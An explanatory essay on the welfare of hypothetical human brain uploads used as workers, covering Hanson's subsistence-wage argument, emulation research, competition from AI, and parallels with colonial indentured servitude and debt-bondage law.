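# The Welfare of Uploaded Minds Made for Labour: Subsistence Wages, Bonded Service and Subjective Time

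## What is an upload, and worse off than whom?

An upload is a working software copy of a particular human brain. Its original is the person, or the earlier upload, from which it was copied. An upload would start with its original's memories, skills and character, then live its own life in a robot body or a virtual one. No human upload exists. Economists and philosophers discuss the idea largely because a copy of a skilled worker could do skilled work from its first day. If such copies are cheap, competition may push their pay down towards the cost of running them. They may begin life in debt or as somebody's property. Those that run fast may live through centuries while the society around them debates reform. Would they live worse than the people around them, and would their lives still be worth living?

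In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson described how uploads could arrive before anyone has a theory of memory, reasoning or the brain as a whole. In his scenario, neuroscientists learn to identify small brain units (synapses, cells, clusters of cells) and to predict how each unit's state changes as it interacts with its neighbours. They then take a brain apart, record the internal state and connections of every unit, and build a model of the whole brain on a computer. If the model of each unit is good enough, the complete model should respond to a given input as the original brain would have. Hanson compares this to porting software, because a programmer who understands the language a program is written in can move it to a new machine without knowing how the program works. In later writing he calls such minds "ems", short for emulations.

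An upload must be an emulation, not just a simulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines a simulation as a model that matches a system's outputs, and an emulation as one that matches them by reproducing their internal causes. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation of the diarist would recall the memory or report that it had none.

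### How an upload differs from a human worker

Copying matters most for the economics. A machine copies the state of an upload's brain to new hardware while the first upload keeps running. The two minds are identical at first, then diverge as their experiences differ. Nobody has to raise or school the new one, so the limits on population are money, factories and law. The uploads descended from one person form a copy family. Hanson thought that billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job.

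The same read-out makes pausing possible. An employer could put an upload in storage on Friday and start it again on Monday, or ten years later. A stored brain state that no computer is running has no experiences, and on waking the upload would notice only that the date had changed. Unlike a human worker between jobs, a stored upload would not need to eat.

Uploads also risk deletion. Running one costs money for hardware, power, cooling, space and upkeep, and Hanson imagines copies that run out of money and face eviction from their own brains and bodies. Where a backup survives, he expects some uploads to treat this as little worse than forgetting a drunken party, and others to treat it as death. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg's point that anybody with access to the system could erase or change the minds on it, or copy them illicitly without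 their knowledge. Chomanski likens this to the dependence of a very small child, except that the upload has an adult's mind and may remain dependent for its whole existence.

Finally, uploads can run at different speeds. The speed factor, k, is the number of years an upload lives through in one calendar year, so its subjective time is k times calendar time. Hanson's worked example is an upload with a human-shaped body about 7 millimetres tall, a brain that draws about 16 watts, and a k of roughly 260. To feel at home it might want an artificial sun that rises 260 times a day. Slow running is possible too, and cheaper: a copy could work fast on one project and then retire at low speed. (Whether a fast mind has more welfare at stake in each hour is a harder matter than the arithmetic suggests.)

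### Would an upload feel anything?

Any worry about the welfare of uploads for their own sake assumes that they are conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be one. Hanson recognised in 1994 that this was open to doubt. He predicted that many people would believe uploads feel, because an upload must act like the original brain and so must act as if it feels.

The argument that uploads would be right to believe they are conscious comes from functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, whatever it is made of. Holden Karnofsky makes the case with two thought experiments in the *Digital People FAQ* on his blog, Cold Takes. In the first, he imagines replacing the neurons in his head one by one with electronic devices that receive and send the same signals, which leaves his behaviour unchanged. If he had noticed his experience fading, he could have said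 so, but that would have changed his behaviour, so he must have noticed nothing. The finished network, removed from his head and fed suitable signals, would be a digital copy of him. In the second, he argues with such a copy, which insists that it is conscious and reasons from the same facts as he does, and he asks what grounds he would have for believing himself but not the copy. I think critics would object that "he would not notice" does not imply "nothing would fade", since by stipulation a mind that had lost all experience would still give the same reports. Karnofsky expects his conclusion to be fairly common among philosophers of mind, though not universal.

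In *Everything and More* (2022), the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argues that functionalism suits beliefs better than it suits feelings. Two leading theories hold that a state is conscious because of its role. On the first, another thought is about the state; on the second, many mental processes can draw on it. Software could fill either role. The biological theory, which Ned Block defends, instead ties consciousness to neural hardware and the interplay of its electrical and chemical signals. Block cites an experiment in which people glimpse three rows of four letters. If the experimenter cues one row after the letters vanish, people can report three or four letters from it, whichever row it is. Without a cue, they can report only three or four of the twelve. They seem to have seen all twelve, and so to experience more than their minds can use, which is a problem for the second theory. Mandelbaum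 adds that a wiring diagram leaves out serotonin, dopamine and many other chemicals that change how neurons behave; in the worm *C. elegans* such chemicals act on every neuron and synapse. He claims only that the biological theory is one of the few live theories we have, not that it is true.

Mandelbaum's two objections differ in force against uploads as Hanson defined them. The point about chemicals counts against copying only the wiring. Hanson's procedure also records the internal state of each unit, and he expected failed early models, with faulty hormonal regulation of emotion, to go mad or attempt suicide. Adding chemistry makes an upload harder to build, perhaps hopelessly so if the copy has to be exact to the molecule, but a builder who managed it would have answered the objection. The biological objection can't be answered this way, because on that theory no extra detail in the software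 would produce feeling. Mandelbaum suspects that an unfeeling upload would also lack desires and so might do nothing at all. That seems wrong for any upload that really behaves like its original, and Karnofsky thinks that unconscious digital people could still be enormously productive. An economy could therefore be full of workers who feel nothing and so cannot be hurt. Bryan Caplan, an economist who expects most uploads to be slaves, also thinks that they would feel nothing.

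### How far brain emulation has come

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and how they connect. The largest complete brain connectomes come from fruit flies. The 2024 connectome of an adult female fly covers 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. On 3 September 2026, Google Research and the HHMI Janelia campus released a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. In *A connectomics milestone*, Google Research calls it the largest brain map to date. It took about ten years to make and covers over 166,000 neurons and about 125 million synapses, according to *10 лет, 166 000 нейронов и 125 млн связей* (2026).

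Researchers have mapped only fragments of mammal brains. In April 2025 an international team presented a map of the wiring and activity in one cubic millimetre of mouse brain, according to the Allen Institute's *The Digital Brain*. Ámbito's *¿Es posible transferir la mente humana a una computadora para siempre?* puts the contents of that sample at more than 200,000 cells and 500 million synapses. A whole mouse brain has about 70 million neurons.

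The estimated cost of mapping a whole mouse brain has fallen steeply. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (Asimov Press), Maximilian Schons reports that in 2023 the Wellcome Trust put the imaging at $200–300 million and the human proofreading at another $7–21 billion, with up to 17 years of work. He now thinks about $100 million and five years could be enough, thanks to tissue that swells for easier imaging, coloured protein labels for individual neurons, and automated proofreading. That is less than $1.50 a neuron, whereas Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recent projects on larval zebrafish cost roughly $100 a neuron. A companion summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), budgets $1 billion for a mouse and $100 billion for a human. The mouse and human figures are all projections, since nobody has done this work.

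A map of a brain's connections is not enough to simulate it. In 2024 a group at Berkeley turned the female fly's connectome into a working model by giving every neuron the same rule: add up the input, fire at a threshold, reset. When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. When they tested the model's predictions on living flies, some held and others failed, according to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука. The map supplied only the layout of the connections and the number of contacts. Another model predicted the type of each synapse, and the modellers set each remaining value to a single number for the whole brain.

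That model underlies a claim made in March 2026, when the startup Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly and showed a virtual insect walking, grooming and feeding. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the published brain code was based on the 2024 work, and that Eon had not released the new part, the link between brain and body. Eon says it will emulate a mouse brain within two years. After the male fly's map came out, hobbyists had virtual flies playing video games, and the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined how the demos worked in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026). He found that in most of the demos whose code he could find, the connectome did not handle every step from sensation to movement, and he concluded that "we have not uploaded flies".

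Size is no longer the obstacle it was. Researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on 14,000 graphics processors. The model ran at 1/120 of natural speed, so five minutes of brain time took about ten hours, and its wiring was guessed from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells. The obstacle now is a lack of data. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has yet recorded the individual spikes of more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once, in any species. Stanford has announced a plan to train a "digital twin" of the human brain on data it will collect over five years, though The Transmitter, in *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), reports open questions about whether it is useful or feasible.

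Schons finds it plausible that his readers will live to see a human brain running on a computer, probably within a few decades. The timing affects whether anyone would employ uploads. Hanson's scenario assumed that uploads would arrive before human-level AI, because someone who owned loyal machines as skilled as people would have little reason to hire anyone. Karnofsky expects roughly the reverse order, with advanced AI speeding up the science needed for uploads. If he is right, we need a separate reason to expect demand for upload workers.

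### Worse off than whom?

Hanson's main example is a contract lawyer, herself an upload, who is deciding whether to let someone pay for a copy of her. She will keep her job, her spouse and her painting, and the copy will start from scratch. In Hanson's account, she may well agree if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, "better to have existed than not". This compares the copy's life with never existing. But if the copy had never existed, there would have been nobody to be worse off, and some philosophers doubt that the comparison makes sense. The usable test is whether the life holds more good than bad for the one who lives it.

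The copy is likely to make a different comparison. It remembers the spouse and the painting and expected to keep them, so it can compare its life with the one its original had or was looking forward to. It won't necessarily find itself worse off. Hanson suggests that many early uploads might be cryonics patients, people frozen after death in the hope of revival, and their originals had nothing further to expect.

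Uploads can also be compared with the other people alive at the time, though the result depends on which of them we choose. Hanson argues that people who never upload could stop working and still grow richer if they held shares in the firms that lend to uploads. He concedes in a footnote that, if each copy counts as one person, taxing uploads to compensate displaced humans would take from the poor to pay the relatively rich. A copy in a city of a billion equally poor copies lives much as most people around it do, but is far poorer than the humans who hold its debt.

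In an invented example where zero is a life that is neither good nor bad, the copy's life scores 10, the original's 60 and the shareholder's 80. The copy's life is worth living, but it is much worse than the life the copy remembers and ranks low in its society. Arguments about uploads often confuse these three comparisons. Hanson says that falling wealth per copy "would not be a bad thing from their point of view", because uploads choose many poorer copies over one richer one. He may be right about the upload that makes the choice, but that doesn't show that a copy fares well compared with its original or its creditors.

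What the scores measure depends on a theory of welfare, which is an account of what makes a life go well for the one who lives it. Hedonism counts pleasure and pain. Desire theories count whether people get what they want, though some versions leave out desires that rest on ignorance or manipulation. Objective-list theories count goods such as friendship, knowledge, achievement and freedom, whether or not the person wants them. Take an upload that enjoys its work, wants nothing else, and has no friends and no power to quit. A hedonist will probably say it is doing well, and so will a desire theorist, unless somebody shaped its wants to suit an employer. A list theorist will say its life lacks important goods. The theories also differ on Caplan's unfeeling slaves. A hedonist will say that a being that feels nothing has no welfare, but a desire or list theorist could say that its life goes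 badly when others thwart its aims, if something without feelings can have aims.

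## Would competition push uploads' pay down to subsistence?

A working upload's earnings will limit the life it can have, whichever theory of welfare is right. Hanson argues that it would earn very little. He starts from the contract lawyer and the offer to pay for a copy of her. For simplicity, he first supposes that she doesn't care whether the world holds more people like her, so she considers only the copy's prospects. She may judge that its life will be worth living if the lawyer's wage it can earn, plus interest on any savings it starts with, covers some minimum standard of living. If lawyers earn well above that minimum, she might agree even to a copy that starts out owing money for its own brain and body. Hanson then considers her own interests as well, since copies would be company but would also compete with her for work. However she weighs these, there is some expected income at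 which she will agree to a copy, and below which she won't.

If lawyers earn more than her minimum, she agrees to be copied, and one more lawyer is looking for work. If the wage is still above her minimum, she can agree again, and so can the copy, which has the same minimum because it has the same mind. The number of lawyers can grow as fast as factories make the hardware and lenders finance it. As the number grows, the wage falls until it reaches her minimum, and then the copying stops.

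Most uploads might refuse to copy themselves on these terms, and wages would fall anyway. Among humans, a lawyer who will work for a pittance can fill one post, and employers have to pay more to fill the others. An upload who will work for a pittance can fill all of them. Hanson therefore expects the wage in each trade to fall to near the lowest that any one capable upload will accept. Many of the earlier lawyers would lose their work even though the number of lawyers had gone up, and a large fraction of those in work would be copies of one person. (A footnote qualifies this slightly. An upload with no rivals could hold back copies and keep its price up, so there must be enough willing uploads that they can't conspire.)

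Pay would take time to fall, because each job differs a little from the next and newcomers learn most of it by watching colleagues. If early uploads lacked good bodies, they would threaten programmers sooner than janitors, and a trade that depends on new ideas may gain little from a million workers who think alike. But even a trade that no upload had ever practised would not be protected from competition for long, because investors could lend a copy the money to learn it whenever the wage was high enough to repay them.

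### The wage condition

In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson breaks the wage into parts: the cost of renting and running the hardware, the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive uploads to compete for the job. With slight changes this becomes

w* = h + d + m

where w* is the yearly wage at which copying stops, h is the running cost, d is the yearly payment on the creation debt, and m is the smallest surplus that any capable upload insists on before agreeing to a copy.

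Suppose a copy needs h = 10 a year to keep running and d = 2 to service its debts. If the least demanding lawyer insists on a surplus of 40, copying stops at a wage of 52. Then an equally good rival appears who insists on only 3. She finds copies worth making at any wage above 15, so she makes them until the wage falls to that level. The first lawyer's copies still need 12 a year, so they can accept the surplus of 3, live on their savings, or stop running. The wage is now 37 a year lower for every lawyer in the trade, though the work and the hardware are the same as before.

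Hanson notes that he means wages per unit of output, not per hour. Suppose the rival, who needs 15, drafts ten contracts a year, while a faster colleague insists on a surplus of 8, and so needs 20, but drafts sixteen. The rival has to charge 1.50 a contract and the colleague only 1.25, so the colleague gets the work and keeps the larger surplus. Competition therefore favours uploads who demand little relative to their output, who aren't necessarily those willing to put up with the most. A talented upload can live fairly well until an equally talented one is willing to do without the comforts.

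### Why the undemanding would become typical

Hanson also claims that minds with modest tastes, like the lawyer who insists on only 3, would take over. He grants that few people who would make productive uploads today would work at subsistence. If values stayed as they are, copying would stop fairly soon, once no capable upload thought another copy worth making. But copying changes which values are common. Unlike children, who often reject their parents' outlook, a copy starts with its original's entire outlook. An upload that values its life even when it is hard keeps making copies after fussier uploads have stopped, and its copies do the same. Before long, most uploads would descend from the few early ones with the most extreme values.

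Investors who want their money back would speed this up by first financing copies of capable people who need little and adapt easily. A cruder method, which Hanson imagines but doesn't advocate, is to try altering an upload's values with the equivalent of drugs, or with torture, and to rerun the experiment from the same saved state until something works. He suspects that ordinary people vary enough to make this unnecessary.

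He does not expect uploads to become as poor as possible. Uploads that copied themselves just for the pleasure of having more of themselves would be numerous for a while and then fall behind. The families that lasted would be those that earned the highest long-run return on everything they bought, including skills and rest. Competition would therefore eliminate what he calls "frills" but keep holidays that make an upload work better. Living standards could fall no lower than subsistence, the point at which any further cut would reduce an upload's output so much that it could not afford even the lower standard.

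An upload with a low m might agree to poor copies because she finds a hard life worth living, or because she doesn't think of the copies as herself and cares little what happens to them. Hanson's prediction that uploads would come to value hard lives holds only if selection removes the indifferent ones. It may partly do so, since a copy that hates its life could work badly and default on its loan. But if misery doesn't lower output, or if somebody other than the copy decides whether to make the next one, low pay could spread without uploads coming to value their lives more.

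### What subsistence buys

An upload on subsistence wages would earn barely enough to pay for its computing, much as a human on such wages earns barely enough for food. In a comment under Caplan's critique of his work on Econlib (2016), Hanson says an upload economy would mostly produce computers, energy, cooling, structures and communication. An upload that can pay for its share of these does not also need food or warmth. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, argues that poor uploads need not suffer hunger, exhaustion, pain, sickness, grime or unexpected death, and that they would spend their leisure in virtual worlds of great comfort and beauty. He told io9 that even spectacular surroundings would cost little compared with running the brain that enjoys them.

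Free time raises the pay an upload needs to cover its running costs. An upload that works eight hours and rests for sixteen must pay for 24 hours of computing with eight hours' earnings. A copy that works the same eight hours and then ends needs only a third as much. At h = 10, the resting upload has to earn 10, while a string of such copies could do the same work for about 3.3. Hanson expects short-lived copies to do most of the work, and expects uploads in general to work perhaps twelve hours of each subjective day.

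Running slowly helps an upload retire because its savings earn interest in calendar time. The cost of running an upload is roughly proportional to its speed, so at a thousandth of full speed, h drops from 10 to 0.01. But the retiree also lives through only a thousandth as much, so a subjective year costs the same as before. If an upload invests one year's surplus of 3 at, say, 5 per cent, it receives 0.15 a year, enough to run at 1.5 per cent of full speed for as long as the investment lasts. Hanson names low interest rates, wars and revolutions as the main threats to such a retirement.

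He also points out that almost all animals have lived near subsistence, as did almost all humans until a few hundred years ago. Caplan replies on Econlib that a middle-class American parent would not feel better for hearing this about their child's future. Caplan has a point, particularly about uploads, because a copy of a well-paid lawyer would remember being well paid, unlike a medieval peasant, who never was.

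### Who gets the gains

Low pay for each upload is compatible with a very rich economy. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, adds machine workers to a standard growth model:

Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ, with L = H + U

In this model, output depends on technology, labour, ordinary computers and other capital. Labour is the sum of humans and the machines that can replace them, which may be uploads or other intelligent machines. Investors move money between ordinary computers and machine workers until both earn the same return, so the wage follows the price of computers. If that price halves every two years, so does the wage.

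With this rate and other deliberately cautious settings, output grows by 45 per cent a year once machine workers are worth building, compared with 4.3 per cent before, and doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. Over ten years the economy becomes about ninety times larger, while the wage falls to 1/32 of its starting level. Humans who kept a constant share of the capital would get richer almost as fast as the economy grew. The price of uploads' hardware falls as fast as their wage, so they could still pay for the computing they run on, but they could afford less and less of anything that had not become cheaper.

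In the worked example, a copy earning 52 pays 12 to its lenders and the suppliers of its hardware and power, and keeps 40. If its wage is 15, it still pays 12, which is now 80 per cent of its pay. *The Age of Em* predicts that wages will take a larger fraction of world income even as each worker earns less. This is consistent with capital owners getting richer, because most of the wage passes through the upload to them.

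In Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, Caplan reports that he and Hanson almost completely agreed on this question by the end of a conversation, and he offers the slogan "Simon for people, Malthus for robots." Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that when population can outgrow output, wages fall to near subsistence. The economist Julian Simon thought that more people bring more knowledge, and with it more wealth. Caplan considers the Malthusian model a colossal failure for human beings over the past few centuries, but he writes in a later Econlib post that it will finally apply once we can copy minds like software.

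The human half of the slogan applies only to humans who own something. Hanson told io9 that those without shares, land or patents might have to rely on charity. Some uploads could also avoid poverty, since one that held assets and refused to make copies could live on its income indefinitely. Caplan argues that even human owners would be in danger if Hanson's general picture were right, because upload society could live through millennia in one calendar year. If each generation of uploads had even a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human wealth, he estimates the chance of a seizure within that year at around 40 per cent. He doesn't expect this himself, because he thinks selection would favour docile uploads that pose no serious threat. Hanson replied on Econlib that he had offered humans a reasonable hope, not a guarantee. He claims only that they could own most of the upload economy "for a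 while".

### Could law or a cartel hold pay up?

The wage condition assumes that anyone may make copies. If the law allowed only ten thousand upload lawyers, employers would have to bid for them, and their wage would stay up. Hanson doubts that such a cap would hold. Without a world government, some country would allow more copies, and even a world government would have to find copies hidden by encryption. He told io9 that a minimum wage has the same weakness, because employers gain more from running hidden copies the further the minimum is above the market wage. *The Age of Em* concedes that strong global coordination could stop wages from falling, but only with surveillance that would be hard to manage.

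Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, adds that a country with strict rules might not be able to keep them. If an upload economy doubles every few weeks, one country that permits unrestricted copying could soon have most of the world's economic and military power, and the rest would have to follow its example or submit to it. This argument depends on the growth rate, as does Hanson's pessimism about regulation. Hanson's working figure is a doubling every month, which makes an economy about 4,000 times larger in a year. Caplan accepts the Malthusian argument about wages but thinks this growth rate is absurd. He expects each jump in speed to run into more bottlenecks, from zoning to natural resources, and would be amazed if uploads even doubled the world's growth rate. If Caplan is right, a country that limited copying would lose ground over decades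 and would have time to negotiate a treaty with its rivals.

A copy family could also limit its own copying. When every member is free to make more copies, the members bid down one another's pay, so Hanson expects some families to decide centrally how many copies to make. They would behave like software firms, which charge well above the cost of one more copy to recover what they spent on development. Shulman describes superorganisms, groups of related uploads whose members will accept deletion for shared aims. He argues that a superorganism could hold back copies and take the profit without help from the courts.

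*Boost For Being Best*, which Hanson drafted for the paperback of his book, estimates what a family would gain from being the best in its trade. Even when families compete as fiercely as possible, the best one can charge for its lead over the runner-up. If employers choose from ten billion people, and productivity varies as wages do today, the best is a little over 3 per cent more productive than the second best. That lead is worth about 20 extra minutes of leisure a day. If the top two families collude against the third, they get 30 and 10 minutes. Hanson calls the 20 minutes an underestimate, because the world's five richest people have each been about 10 per cent richer than the next, and a gap of that size would give roughly an hour. These are small gains for a cartel of the most capable workers, and the workers might not receive them. When a reader objected that a family could spend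 its surplus on something other than leisure, Hanson agreed that it isn't obvious how the family would spend it.

A cartel must also stop its members from accepting lower wages. A copy that will lose its hardware if it holds out for the family rate has a strong reason to accept less, and its own copies could then undercut the whole family. Families have some leverage over such a copy because they pay for its training and marketing and can demand a share of its wages by contract. That contract helps only if someone enforces it and nobody steals a copy.

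A government coordinating the whole world, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, would solve the problem of rival countries. His *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) includes a scenario called "The Mindless Outsourcers", in which evolutionary competition begins with people who upload and copy themselves. In Shulman's summary, Bostrom worries that unrestrained competition among uploads could largely remove happiness, humour and conscious experience from the future, which would be far worse than low wages.

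Shulman thinks uploads might make a singleton easier to build. Copies of one trusted official could staff a police force, and fresh copies from the same saved state could replace them before their loyalties drifted. Rival powers could enforce a treaty with joint inspection teams that include copies from each side. Superorganisms compete ruthlessly because their members accept deletion, and that same willingness could let them end the competition. A government with these tools could protect a decent wage. But Shulman points out that it could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny equally well, and his argument doesn't show that the better outcome is more likely.

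### At running cost, or above it?

*The Age of Em* predicts slightly higher pay than the 1994 essay. Hanson expects that once copies of about 1,000 people are competing for jobs, with about 1,000 useful small adjustments to their minds available, almost all wages will be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. Some readers take the book to imply wages of about twice the hardware cost, and object that by its own reasoning wages should equal that cost. They argue that owners will auction any computing capacity that comes free, and that an upload that would otherwise stop running will bid everything it can earn. Shulman likewise expects perfect competition to leave uploads with just enough to subsist.

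Under the wage condition, an original can hold out for a surplus of 3 before a copy is made, and a lender can hold out for repayments of 2. Once the copy is running, its bargaining position is weaker, and it may prefer working for 10 to not running at all. In a glut, existing uploads could therefore bid the wage down to h, which is 10. The wage would not stay there, because nobody could recover the cost of creating or training a copy, so nobody would finance new ones. As old workers retire (Hanson expects minds to lose their flexibility within a few subjective centuries), the wage has to climb back to at least 12 before anyone will replace them. It reaches 15 only if the uploads who agree to new copies still insist on the surplus of 3.

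The two sides may disagree partly because they count costs differently. Hanson estimates that uploads would spend about as much on energy and cooling as on renting their hardware. If so, a wage of twice the hardware rent would cover rent, power and cooling with nothing left over, and both sides would be describing the same subsistence wage. A wage above total costs would matter a good deal to the worker. An upload with costs of 12 could save or turn down a bad employer if it earned 20, but not if it earned 12.

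### If AI does the work for less

All of this assumes that employers have no cheaper way to get the work done, such as AI. Hanson told io9 that human-level AI was probably two to four centuries away. He had asked veteran researchers how far their own subfields had moved towards human-level ability in twenty years, and they typically answered 5 to 10 per cent of the way. *The Age of Em* therefore assumes that AI will be less than halfway to human ability when uploads arrive.

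That forecast now looks implausible. Belkin's *Lena, or the road not taken* (2026) revisits a 2021 short story in which the world runs millions of copies of one man's scanned brain to do jobs such as driving, translation and report writing. By 2026, AI already matched or exceeded the fictional uploads at many of these tasks, while brain mapping had got only as far as the fruit fly. Belkin concludes that there will probably never be economic demand for simulated human brains, which carry the legacy of evolution for survival. Using one to write code, in Belkin's view, would make no more sense than using a person to do long division.

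Belkin's list doesn't include every task, so "ever" may be too strong. The answer depends on how much AI costs relative to an upload. Let c be what an employer pays for AI to do a year of an upload's work. No employer will pay the upload more than c. Suppose running costs are h = 10 and debt payments are d = 2. If c is 20, it doesn't affect the wage of 15. If c falls to 11, existing uploads can cover their running costs but not their debts, and nobody will lend to create more. If c falls to 4, an upload can't earn enough to pay for its own hardware.

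At present h is enormous. The Fudan simulation ran at 1/120 of natural speed on 14,000 graphics processors. At that efficiency, one upload running at human speed would need about 1.7 million of them, and no employer would rent that many to get one lawyer. Purpose-built hardware would be much more efficient, but AI also gets cheaper while that hardware is being developed.

Matthew Barnett made a similar argument about humans in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). He writes output as Y = A · L^a · K^b, where A is technology, L is labour and K is capital. The wage is the value of what one more worker adds, a · A · L^(a−1) · K^b, which falls as L grows because a is less than one. If a were 0.6, ten times as many workers with the same capital and technology would cut the wage by about 60 per cent. An AI that can replace people in every task adds to L as fast as factories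 can build hardware. Barnett thinks better technology may outweigh this for years. In the long run, he expects innovation to run into physical limits and land and energy to stay scarce, so that the wage falls to what it costs to run the cheapest worker. He guesses that human wages have a one in three chance of falling below human subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

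Economists often answer such forecasts by pointing to comparative advantage, the idea that even if AI is better at everything, people can still specialise in what they are least bad at. Barnett replies that this guarantees some trade but not a wage anyone can live on. In Hanson's scenario, uploads earn at least their running cost because they are the cheapest workers available. Applied to uploads, Barnett's reasoning suggests they could earn less than that if they had to compete with AI, which might be cheaper because it need not have the fatigue and poor memory that uploads would inherit from humans.

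One reply to Barnett is that AI belongs under capital, K, instead of labour. Machines have replaced particular workers for two centuries while making the rest more productive, and wages rose. AI will probably take over jobs unevenly, and people may keep jobs that require a licence, where mistakes are very costly, or where customers want a human being. Barnett's case depends on AI that can replace people at everything, so his prediction fails for as long as important tasks remain for humans. Such tasks could also provide the missing reason to employ uploads, if the law and customers accept an upload as human enough. But this would not protect uploads' pay, because once one capable upload is allowed into a protected trade, its copies can fill it and the wage goes to h + d + m as before.

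The number of poor uploads therefore depends heavily on whether uploads or cheap AI comes first. If cheap AI comes first, investors have little reason to finance copies for work, and no large class of subsistence workers develops. Belkin expects uploads to escape forced labour in this way, because of its inefficiency rather than anyone's scruples. Uploads that were already working when AI undercut them would be worse off. With c at 4, each would lose at least 6 a year by running at full speed, whether it worked or not. It could slow down and live on any savings it had, or let someone put it in storage, but its lender would still expect the 2.

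## Would a copy start life owing its labour?

A new copy has no money, so somebody else must pay for its computer, its body and any training it needs. In Hanson's 1994 paper, a lender advances the price and the copy repays it from its wages. The lender could be the person who was copied or anyone else. Hanson adds in a note that the deal could also resemble a joint investment, in which the lender shares the risk that the copy earns less than expected.

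A copy's debt depends on what it has to buy. If it rents its computer, the hardware is a running cost, and the debt covers only its training and its share of the scan. In a family with a million trained members, each member's share of those costs can be very small. A copy that has to buy its hardware and learn a new trade on credit will owe far more.

Hanson needs these debts to be enforceable, because the investment income he expects humans to live on depends on a large part of uploads' wages going to pay off loans. He offers two ways to discourage default, both of which the law would have to allow. Lenders could refuse to lend to an upload if any other copy in its family had purposely defaulted, or they could lend to the family as a whole.

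Both methods make it harder for a copy to leave, though neither forces it to keep working. If lenders punish the whole family, a copy that defaults ruins its relatives' credit, and they can no longer finance new copies or training. If the family has borrowed jointly, the relatives must pay what the copy owed. For example, if a hundred copies owe 20 each and ten stop paying, the other ninety each owe about 22. Joint borrowers will therefore care which job each member has and how hard it works, and may well object when one wants to leave a bad employer.

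In return, the family helps a copy that proves ill-suited to its job or has bad luck. But if the family are all contract lawyers, a fall in lawyers' pay leaves every member short of money at once, so the help fails when the most copies need it.

### Indentured servants in colonial America

A copy that cares nothing for its relatives could still leave its debt unpaid, so a lender might want a claim on the labour itself. English emigrants to colonial America paid for their passage by selling such claims. In the early 1620s the voyage cost about £6, while an unskilled labourer in full-time work in England earned perhaps £10–15 a year, according to David Galenson's *The Rise and Fall of Indentured Servitude in the Americas* (1984). Few labourers could save that much. Instead, a servant signed a contract, called an indenture, with a merchant, who shipped him across the Atlantic and sold the contract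 to a planter. The planter fed and housed him for a term of years, and could sell him for whatever remained of it. At the end of the term the servant received "freedom dues", a payment set by colonial law, from the planter who then held his contract. Galenson notes that over half of the Europeans who came to the colonies between the 1640s and the Revolution were indentured servants.

The planter bought only the servant's labour, but he also gained a good deal of control over the servant's person. Servants could not marry during their terms, go into business for themselves or choose where to live. Galenson assumes that, given these conditions, emigrants would strongly have preferred to save up and travel as free people. A copy can't save up first, because it doesn't exist until somebody has paid for it, so only its original can save on its behalf.

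Galenson (1981), in *The Market Evaluation of Human Capital*, examined the contracts of almost 4,000 servants, from Middlesex in 1683–84 and London in 1718–59. Since everyone owed about the same sum, he predicted that servants who could earn more would serve for less time. Adults normally served four years, so he tested the prediction on servants under 21, whose terms varied more, and the contracts supported it. In the London contracts, servants under 15 served nearly three years longer than 20-year-olds. A 15-year-old with a trade got a term 21 per cent shorter than an unskilled servant of the same age. Servants bound for the West Indies, where the work was harder and more of them died, also got shorter terms.

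Terms also varied with the cost of delivery. Servants who signed in August for the mainland colonies served almost six months less than those who signed in January. Galenson suggests this was because ships left more often in late summer, so merchants had to feed and lodge their recruits for less time before sailing.

The few surviving auction records suggest that merchants made little profit. When a ship sold 68 servants in Virginia around 1637, the usual price was 500 pounds of tobacco, only 11 per cent more than two free passengers had paid for the same voyage. If lenders to uploads competed as hard as these merchants, a copy would owe little more than it cost to make. A lender with the only trained copy of a good lawyer would have no competition and could charge whatever future copies of her were able to pay.

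Unlike a debt, an indenture ended on a set date, which matters a great deal when wages are changing. A servant who came into money could not free himself by repaying the fare, but he also did not have to serve longer if tobacco prices fell, because the planter took that loss. Servants who ran away did have to serve longer, usually by a multiple of the time they had been absent.

### When does a debt become bondage?

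International law prohibits some of these arrangements but not all. The United Nations' *Supplementary Convention on the Abolition of Slavery* (1956) requires states to abolish debt bondage. Debt bondage arises when a debtor pledges his own services, or "those of a person under his control", as security for a debt, and either the reasonably assessed value of the work does not go towards paying off the debt, or the work has no defined nature or no limit on its length. An ordinary borrower promises money rather than work. He may earn it wherever he likes, and the lender can sue him if he doesn't pay.

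The words about a person under the debtor's control fit uploads uncomfortably well. An original who borrows to make a copy, and pledges the copy's labour as security, could be doing just what the definition describes. (This is so even if she would have made the same pledge for herself. Whether her agreement binds the copy is another matter.)

American law puts more weight on the right to quit. Peonage is compulsory service to pay off a debt, and federal law forbids it. In *Clyatt v. United States* (1905), the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished it from voluntarily working off a debt. A voluntary worker can quit at any time and owe only damages for breaking the contract, while a peon can leave only by paying the debt. The Court held that service can be peonage even if the worker agreed to it at the start.

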